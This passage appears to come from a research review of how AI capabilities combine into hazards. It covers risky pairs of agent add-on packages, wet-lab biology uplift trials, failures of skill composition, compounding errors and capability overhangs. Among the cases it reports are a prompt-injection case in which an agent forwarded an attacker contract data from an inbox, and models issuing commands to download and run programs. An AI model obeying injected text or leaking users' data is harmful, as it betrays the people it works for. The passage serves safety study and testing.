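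The estimate for pairs comes from multiplying 18.2% by 22.25%, which gives 4.05% of pairs, or about 8,600. This assumes that the items in a pair are either all real or all not real. Suppose one flagged pair has three items and another has one. If only the first pair's three items are real, 75% of the items are real but only half of the pairs are risky. If each pair has one real item, half of the items are real but both pairs are risky.

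The same audit implies about 14,400 real items in total. By that estimate, at most 6.78% of pairs are risky, which would require each item to belong to a different pair. The share could be below 4% if real items cluster in pairs that match many combinations.

About one pair in 25 is risky, and ten packages form 45 pairs, so ten packages chosen at random from the 651 would include nearly two risky pairs on average. Users don't choose packages at random, though, and many will also have installed one of the 869 packages that are risky on their own.

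### What models did when asked

A risky pair of add-ons gives an agent the means to do harm, but the agent still has to use them. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would do so, using pairs that together let an agent download, save and run a file, a sequence that attackers use to install malicious software. They put the text of both add-ons in the model's prompt and explicitly asked it to download and run a program. Each model had nine attempts, three with each of three pairs.

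Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight attempts and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. The researchers tested six models from other companies without tools, so they could record only whether each model agreed to the request. Two DeepSeek models agreed all nine times, and Qwen3.7-max agreed in full once.

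In a control experiment, they gave these six models the same request and changed only the packages. Each model had three attempts per condition.

| Packages in the prompt | Attempts in which the model agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First package of a risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second package of a risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| Risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Models agreed most often when they had no packages, and they agreed no more often with a risky pair than with an unrelated one. In this experiment, then, the models were responding to the request rather than to the combination of packages. The numbers are small, and the control left out Haiku 4.5, which had the most striking results of the Claude models. Wang and colleagues do not explain why packages lowered the rate of agreement. Perhaps the extra text made the request look out of place.

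The control measured propensity, but packages are supposed to add capability. A model that is willing to leak a file still needs a way to read it and a way to send it, and a control without tools could not test for that. However, the packages probably added no capability in the Claude trials. Those models had a command line, and the researchers had turned off the prompts that ask a user for approval, so Haiku 4.5 could have downloaded and run a program without any packages installed.

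Many agents in ordinary use may already be able to read files and go online before any package is added. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, the tools listed in a package are ones the agent may use without asking the user while it handles a request with that package. Every other tool stays available. For such an agent, two packages might add only instructions and remove a couple of approval prompts. A package adds a new power when it supplies something the agent lacked, such as access to an email account.

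### Experiments in which the second package mattered

Li and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which an agent had one package for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. The user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. A message from an attacker asked the agent to use the sending package to forward emails about an audit, and the agent sent the attacker contract amounts and supplier names. When the researchers removed the sending package and reran the experiment with the same messages, the agent refused. This is only one case, but unlike the SkillReact control, it tested an agent that could take actions and changed which packages that agent had.

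They also searched 13,598 packages that ClawHub had labelled clean and found 612 risky chains, in which text planted by an attacker and read through one package could lead the agent to misuse another. Attacks on these chains succeeded 79% of the time on average across nine pairings of an agent framework with a model. A second scanner, made by Cisco, also rated every package safe in 84 of the chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one package in nearly all the others, so a stricter check of single packages would have given some warning.

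These chains are far rarer than SkillReact's risky pairs. Li and colleagues found only 13 among 1,062 popular packages, though they do not claim to have found every chain. Those packages form about 563,000 pairs, so even if every chain were a pair, the rate would be one in 43,000, compared with SkillReact's one in 25. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, and neither rate means much without them. Li and colleagues counted a chain only if the agent could see the first package's output and pass it to the next, and a plausible task would lead it to do so. SkillReact required only the right powers and a plausible harm.

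In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in simulated environments. The models produced a harmful outcome in 33.6% of trials on average when they had two packages, compared with 0% to 1.4% when they had only one of the two. The rate with both packages ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The low rates for single packages are partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a trial as harmful only if the agent found a target with one package and acted on the same target with the other.

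The second experiment is more informative. Five models each faced 401 requests to install a harmful package. On average, they installed it 1.1% of the time without an endorsement and 83.9% of the time when a security-review package had endorsed it first. Here a package that looked harmless did change which requests the models would accept. In a third experiment, favourable but non-binding advice from another package raised ten models' average approval rate for risky requests from 15.7% to 34.0%.

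### Parts that can be listed

A registry lists its packages, and anyone can open their files and look for the powers they use, whereas nobody can list all the skills inside a model. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, since SkillReact's eight powers allow only 256 sets. Each of its ten dangerous combinations contains at least one dangerous pair of powers, so any group of packages with a dangerous combination must include a single package or a pair of packages that has one too. Testers therefore don't need to check groups of three or more. Wang and colleagues report that comparing a new package with all the others in their collection takes less than a millisecond, and they propose that agents do this whenever a user installs something.

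Such a check would still cover only the combinations on its list, and it would depend on correctly identifying what each package can do. When a language model relabelled 50 of the packages, its labels for which ones could read files matched those of SkillReact's scanner barely more often than chance would predict. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a dataset of 67,453 package versions, compares three other scanners. All three flagged the same package in only 0.69% of cases, and 82% of the packages with any flag were flagged by a single scanner. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners check for different kinds of problems.

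False alarms would be a problem for users too. If SkillReact's check warned about every flagged pair, a user with nine packages who added a tenth would get about two warnings on average, and most of them would probably be false.

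## Strong biology test scores and a laboratory trial that found little effect

Strong abilities can combine to create less risk than people fear, even though add-ons that look harmless alone can be risky together. By 2025, AI models were answering hard questions about laboratory work better than specialists, and some researchers worried that a beginner with such a model might build a virus. In a trial in a real laboratory, beginners with AI models completed the core tasks about as rarely as those with only the internet.

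### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virus research, such as what to change when a procedure fails. Time reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

These scores look low because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that questions of this kind list between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer has to pick out all the true ones. Strict marking also magnifies small differences in accuracy. On questions with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 22% of questions right, and someone who is correct 85% of the time will get 44%.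 So o3 may have been only modestly better than the experts at judging each statement, even though its score was twice as high.

Newer models score higher. *Section 2* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's score as 57%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the model Beam among the best on the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. Comparisons over time are rough, because the Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test and eWeek earlier reported 322. The Beam report also warns that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse and does not show whether a model could help someone carry it out from start to finish.

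Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could make use of AI models' biology knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight sets of tasks, including the virology test. All the work was on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models.

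### 153 beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

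Participants worked alone and were given goals but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI and five without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the success rate for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

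| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences in the core and extension tasks was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference for growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this one significant result is weak evidence.

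The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the trial does not establish one.

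So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that about 150 participants would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

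Even so, the result was far from what most forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. Four of the 77 trial participants who had AI succeeded, which suggests a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so 27% was clearly too high. After the results, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

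### Unpractised hands, poor questions and wrong advice

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But lack of practice does not fully explain the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

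Beginners may also not have known what to ask, or when to distrust an answer. For example, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

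Some of the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA task. They found that only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a workable choice of materials and method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 who requested the correct materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made it look as though most had failed during the lab work. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

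So 48 people made no final attempt that could have worked, whatever their practical skill, and another 17 failed with a workable plan. With 12 successes from 29 workable plans, the success rate at the bench was 41%. The rate for all participants would probably have been lower, since people who chose badly might also have been worse at the practical work. But choosing the materials was a task for a computer, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

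Errors can also build up over a long procedure, but the trial tested this only within each task. Participants received ready-made DNA for producing the virus, so a mistake in the DNA task could not ruin the virus task. If someone built a virus from scratch, an early mistake could ruin later steps.

The trial can show the effect of giving beginners access to AI, but on its own it cannot separate these causes. As METR points out, such a trial measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it. The notebooks help distinguish a bad plan from bad work at the bench, at least for one task, but they are less useful for deciding whether a bad plan came from the model or from a poor question. The trial had no group given a correct written plan, which would have isolated practical skill, and no group given expert-written questions to ask the model, which would have isolated skill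 at asking.

### A hazard that needed no hands

Beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study gained much more from AI, and one obvious reason is that their tasks were done entirely on a computer. In discussing misuse, Zhang and colleagues cite an older case that shows how easily a harmful combination can arise when software does all the work. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reversed one objective of an existing drug-design tool so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

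The tool could already propose molecules and predict how toxic they would be. Combining these abilities to design harmful molecules took a single change and did not depend on a beginner following advice or carrying out an experiment. But the researchers did not make the substances the tool designed. A predicted poison may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make, and anyone who wanted to use one would still have to do the practical work that most participants in the laboratory trial failed at.

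Machines may take over some of that work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot. The model needed to see error messages and correct its instructions, but the robot then completed a routine DNA procedure in all three attempts. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 improved the efficiency of another DNA procedure 79-fold. Neither experiment tested a beginner working alone, but both weaken the assumption that models can help only with work done on a computer.

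Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that security should not rely on people's inexperience at all, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results for growing cells give this some support, but the low success rates for DNA and virus production show that skills considered basic can still be hard for a beginner.

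### What developers conclude about newer models

Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about today's models. Its conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier. But they could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, which made it harder. The trial did not include experts, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

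Evidence on newer models still comes mostly from computer tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares this trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, warns that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. Its own test of 100 routine tasks uses raw experimental data. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

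Anthropic nevertheless treats its recent models as dangerous enough to need safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 above the first threshold and below the second, CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. An outside review by MCNAIR highlighted how much that finding depends on labor-intensive tests.

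The trial does not refute the CB-1 judgement, which concerns newer models and people with a basic technical background, who may know more than the participants did. A developer may also want to act before it has proof. Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, partly because its own tests found that the model helped beginners with questions about acquiring biological weapons. The laboratory results suggest that such tests can overstate what a beginner would achieve, but are too imprecise to show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

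A developer could not easily have waited for better evidence. According to METR, four people spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, to check whether the quicker tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. That would work best for models whose developers can still tighten safeguards after release.

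## Whether weakness at combining skills keeps hazards rare

In the laboratory trial, strong test scores did not turn into practical ability, partly because beginners had to combine the models' information with their own manual skills. A more general argument for optimism is that models are bad at combining skills themselves. A model may be good at chemistry, coding and planning, yet fail at any task that needs all three. Causing serious harm usually takes many steps, most of which have to succeed. If models tend to fail wherever one skill has to feed into another, long harmful combinations would almost always fail, and most theoretical hazards would never work in practice.

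The argument that weakness at combining skills keeps hazards rare can apply only to how often a combination works, not to how many combinations work. GPT-4's success rate on Skill-Mix fell from 36% with five skills to 29% with six, but the number of possible sets drawn from 1,000 skills rises 166-fold over the same step. For the number of working sets to shrink, the success rate would have to fall by more than 99% with each added skill. Weak combining could still protect people if it made each hazardous combination too unreliable to be useful.

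### Facts that models know but fail to join

The best-known evidence dates from 2022, when Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts that took two steps of recall. The models consistently failed even when they could answer each step separately, which Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets from x to f(x), and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not directly from x to g(f(x)). They also found it in newer models, on a wider range of tasks.

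In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters recalled nearly all the single facts behind 20 two-step questions, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly as first worded. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would typically stop after the first step and answer "Denmark". The gap between recalling facts and combining them varies between tests. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed at most 18% of the two-step questions in this way.

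A model that answers a two-step question correctly may have seen the answer in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on hundreds of fictional couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, the models did no better than chance, although they recalled both facts perfectly.

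Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle fact causes the failure. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but a two-step question also requires it to use "Hay" to start another search, and its internal representation of the name may not suit both purposes. Writing the name down solves this, as writing out the steps did for GPT-3's sums. This is a guess, but it fits earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that models often retrieve the middle fact without using it.

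Models can combine facts under some conditions. In another of Balesni and colleagues' experiments, only the first fact was invented (a fictional person's favourite programming language), while the second was real (who created that language). Llama 3 8B immediately answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it could not have scored much above that. Models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can understate models' abilities and that memorised answers can overstate them.

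Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. A January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without writing any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. A two-step question requires one join between facts, and a three-step question requires two. If Gemini makes each join successfully 60% of the time, it should make two in a row 36% of the time, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation gives Opus 4 about 10%, compared with its actual 7%. Models therefore seem able to join facts silently some of the time, and their success rate has been rising.

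### Multiplication, puzzles and *Faith and Fate*

Models can still fail when they write out every step. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem that can be made longer: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest total. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three kinds of problem, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

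Further training did not fix this weakness. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which it was almost perfect on problem sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same result. The models usually got single steps right, and more wrong values came from earlier mistakes carried forward than from new ones. When the fine-tuned model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82% of its correct answers followed working that contained an error. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns from their training data rather than applying a method.

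This is good evidence about the models of 2023 but much weaker evidence about a current agent, which can multiply with a calculator.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) looks at operations instead of facts. The experimenters taught small open models six ways of altering a string of digits. They trained each one separately, as a short block of learned values placed in front of the model's input, and left the model itself unchanged. One block shifts the digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782, and another swaps the two digits in each neighbouring pair, which turns that into 66747328. They also taught models six edits to simple records.

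The models had the skills but failed to combine them. No model averaged more than 7.6% correct when two blocks were in the same prompt. The averages were between 88% and 100% when the experimenters called the model twice and gave it the first result as input for the second call.

Even a combination that works may work only with one version of a skill. The experimenters retrained each digit skill next to fixed partners until the median pair was right 98% of the time on one model and 95% on another. When they replaced the partners with newly trained blocks that did the same operations, each at least 90% reliable alone, the medians fell to 13% and 0.5%. The order of the skills can matter as much. *Skill Neologisms* had reported that separately learned skills combine well, but when the experimenters repeated one of its tests, they got about 13% in one order and 44% to 90% in the other.

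The study was limited to artificial tasks and models of no more than 7 billion parameters, and the models could not write out their reasoning. The experimenters tried many changes to the models' internals but did not find the cause. How the models learned the skills also seems to matter. When the largest model got its record edits as written instructions with examples, it did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of the 18 pairs that changed different parts of a record. People usually add skills to deployed agents as written instructions, so the study's worst figures probably do not apply to those agents.

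### Teaching a model to combine

Models can learn to combine skills, so their weakness at it may not keep hazards rare as their separate skills improve. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on texts that showed up to three skills, and the models got better at combinations they had not seen. With five skills, though, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat still succeeded only 2% of the time. The number of skills in each training text mattered more than the number of texts. They got better results from 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, than from 10,000 texts with at most two.

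Larger gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 ways of altering a string of letters, such as removing the vowels, each under a meaningless name like "func_16". The model then practised by reinforcement learning. After practice on single functions, it solved about 90% of single-function problems but almost none that applied three functions in a row. Practice on pairs raised its score on problems with three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on those with four from 1% to 15%, even though the test used functions that were absent from the practice pairs.

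The kind of training mattered. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, it never scored above 2.6% on combinations of three functions. Before it practised on pairs, most of the model's failures came from ignoring some of the functions or misreading how they fitted together. Afterwards it never ignored them, and most of its remaining errors were within a single function.

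The training also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the game's basic arithmetic scored about 17% on three-number puzzles. After training on combinations of string functions, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown, it scored 35%. A model trained on the string combinations that never learned the basics of the game failed completely.

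That transfer is the most worrying result here because it suggests that training a model to combine harmless skills could also make it better at combining dangerous ones, provided it already has the component skills. Nobody in this line of research has tested a dangerous combination, and letter puzzles are very different from network attacks. But such an effect would fit Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking.

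Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on larger ones. Given 32 tries per puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once. Park and colleagues also removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer version of it, and a model still learned to produce solutions of those forms.

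Some solution structures stayed harder than others, even for the largest model. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to commit to dividing before it has worked out the divisor. Of the smallest model's four-number solutions that divided one number by an expression made of the other three, 61% were correct, compared with 88% of those that divided one pair by another. For the largest model, the figures were 80% and 91%. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. If it also holds outside arithmetic, plans whose early steps become useful only much later should be among the last to become reliable.

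Researchers disagree about how much a model must already have learned before reinforcement learning can improve its ability to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's chains of arithmetic problems only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model gained nothing, even though it had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with practice on sequences of them. Practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences, while practice on sequences usually helped with both. On the most complex tasks, models did the single operations almost perfectly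 but solved almost none of the long problems.

These studies agree that a model does not learn to combine skills just by practising each one. They differ on whether reinforcement learning can teach this to a model that starts with no ability to combine skills. That disagreement may not matter much for a general-purpose model, since its training text contains many examples of people combining skills.

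### How errors compound over a long task

Dziri and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect long tasks to fail. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the most that the chance of returning from a wrong result to a right one can be. After n steps, the result can be right because it was right before and the model made no mistake, or because it was wrong and the model recovered. The probability s_n that it is right therefore satisfies

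s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s_(n−1) + c

As the number of steps in a task grows, the upper bound on a model's chance of success falls exponentially towards c / (c + ε), where ε is the chance of making a mistake at each step and c is the chance of recovering from one. If a model recovers from mistakes only by luck, c is close to zero, and a long enough task will almost certainly fail.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on c being small. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes one answer without revising it, but not for an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and fixes the fault. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10% at each of 32 steps, and treat the limit as exact. With no recovery, the agent finishes correctly 3% of the time. That rises to 50% if it has a 10% chance of repairing an error at each later step, and to 83% if it has a 50% chance.

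Even if a model cannot recover from errors, compounding errors do not keep a task out of reach for long. The next table shows this for the 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network, again assuming that the steps are equally hard and independent.

| Success at each step | All 32 steps, one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
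| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A seemingly minor improvement in the success rate of each step, from 90% to 99%, would raise the success rate of the whole attack from one in 29 to nearly three in four. This would look like a sudden new ability to anyone who had tried only the whole attack, and only a few times.

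### When trying again helps

The last two columns of the table count an attacker as successful if any attempt works. That is fair only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can. Someone with 100 different recipes for a poison, three of them correct, is hardly better off than someone with one recipe, unless the correct ones match each other or there is an easy way to test them.

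Retries also help only if the attempts fail for different reasons. A model that scores 3% on a test of 100 tasks might have a 3% chance on every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 95 of them. Or it might always solve the same three tasks and never the other 97, so 100 attempts at each would still solve only three. The single-attempt score is the same in both cases, so a tester has to repeat the attempts to tell them apart.

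Users can overcome some failures to combine skills just by retrying, but not others. On two-function problems, Yuan and colleagues' model without practice in combining functions largely caught up with the practised one when both had many tries. On harder problems, the practised model's lead grew with more tries. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points on a single try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes the same pattern in a different artificial setting, where a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

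Retrying a single step takes much less work than retrying the whole task. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices when it fails, and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 99%. It then completes a 32-step task 72% of the time instead of 3%, with about three extra steps. An agent that could check only the final result would need 37 full attempts for the same chance of success. This helps explain why scaffolds that showed a model each step's result raised hacking scores more than repeated attempts did.

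### Rare enough to miss

A low success rate per attempt protects people most when an attacker gets few attempts, or when each failure wastes a lot of time or money or raises an alarm. It protects them much less when attempts take little time or money. It also makes the hazard harder to find before release, because testers' attempts fail as often as anyone else's would.

Suppose testers try a harmful task ten times before release, and users later try it 1,000 times in total. The table shows how likely it is that all ten tests fail and at least one user succeeds.

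| Success rate per attempt | All 10 tests fail | At least one user succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1% | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

A hazard that depends on combining skills is most likely to come as a surprise when a model can combine them only occasionally. A model that is very bad at combining them will harm hardly anyone. If a model is good at it, the first few tests will reveal the hazard while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will probably pass those tests and then show the hazard after release. As models get better at combining skills, a given hazard may go through this intermediate stage before it becomes obvious.

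Ten failures are also weak evidence because, at the usual 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. A hundred failures lower that limit to 3%. AISI's longest hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so a developer could afford 1,000 attempts at a few important tasks, but not at every task a user might think of. One user's success can also matter more than a tester's, because the user can publish the method and let others use it without repeating the failed attempts.

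Testers can get some warning by recording whether any attempt succeeded, as well as the average score. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a model soon produced most kinds of five-number solution at least once, well before it could produce them reliably. An average score would have hidden those first successes. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps is a less dependable way to estimate success on the whole task. For the invented couples and birthplaces, it would have predicted near-perfect answers where the models did no better than chance. It would also underestimate an agent that repairs its own mistakes.

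### Joining supplied from outside the model

The clearest failures above happened when a model had to combine skills in one go. Balesni and colleagues' models usually found the birthplace once they could write down the spouse's name, and the digit skills worked together once the experimenters split the task into two calls. Neither fix required changing the model after it had learned the skills, and anyone who can write a prompt or a short program can apply them.

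A scaffold can also divide up the work without a person specifying every step. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model inside a scaffold that keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, calls a model again on each piece and assembles the results. Each call handles a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is new. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle versions between 2 and 64 times as long, and it improved more on them than the same model did without a scaffold.

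The design of the scaffold mattered. A more conventional one did well when a few lines of code could solve the problem at any length, but struggled when the task needed separate judgements about many pieces of text. All the tasks involved searching and sorting documents, so although they show that a scaffold can make up for weakness at combining skills, they don't establish that it can do so for every kind of harm.

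Models' weakness at combining skills without writing out the steps may do more to help catch harmful plans than to prevent them. If a model has to write down its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, a person or another model can read it and intervene. This was one reason for Balesni and colleagues' experiments. They caution that trivia questions are a poor substitute for the reasoning that matters most, such as working out how to deceive an evaluator. The facts needed for that reasoning may all be in the prompt, where models combine them more easily. They suggest testing the protection directly by giving agents harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

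## What later discoveries mean for capability overhangs and forecasts

A hazard that a model produces once in a hundred tries is part of its capability overhang until somebody notices it. Nobody can measure an overhang directly, because it consists of abilities that haven't been found, so researchers have to infer its size from past discoveries and from how developers now train their models. Developers face a related forecasting problem, because they need to judge from a few thousand tests what a billion uses will bring out.

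### How large the overhang is now

People who think the overhang is large point to how companies spend their effort. A company begins work on its next model long before it has finished exploring the current one, and far more research goes into the newest models than into old ones. GPT-3's users found abilities within weeks that its developer had missed, and people have kept finding better prompts and scaffolds since. Nobody can name the abilities still hidden in today's models, but that is weak evidence against a large overhang, since hardly anyone could have named chain-of-thought prompting in June 2020. If the overhang is large, a model may already be well past a danger threshold when a test first shows it reaching that threshold.

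Sceptics usually reply that reinforcement learning has drawn out most of the easily reached abilities since GPT-4. Developers now use it on a huge number of tasks, so models learn many of the approaches in training that users once had to find by trial and error. Sceptics also point to everyday experience. When a model fails to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, it often seems not to understand the code, and a cleverer prompt rarely helps.

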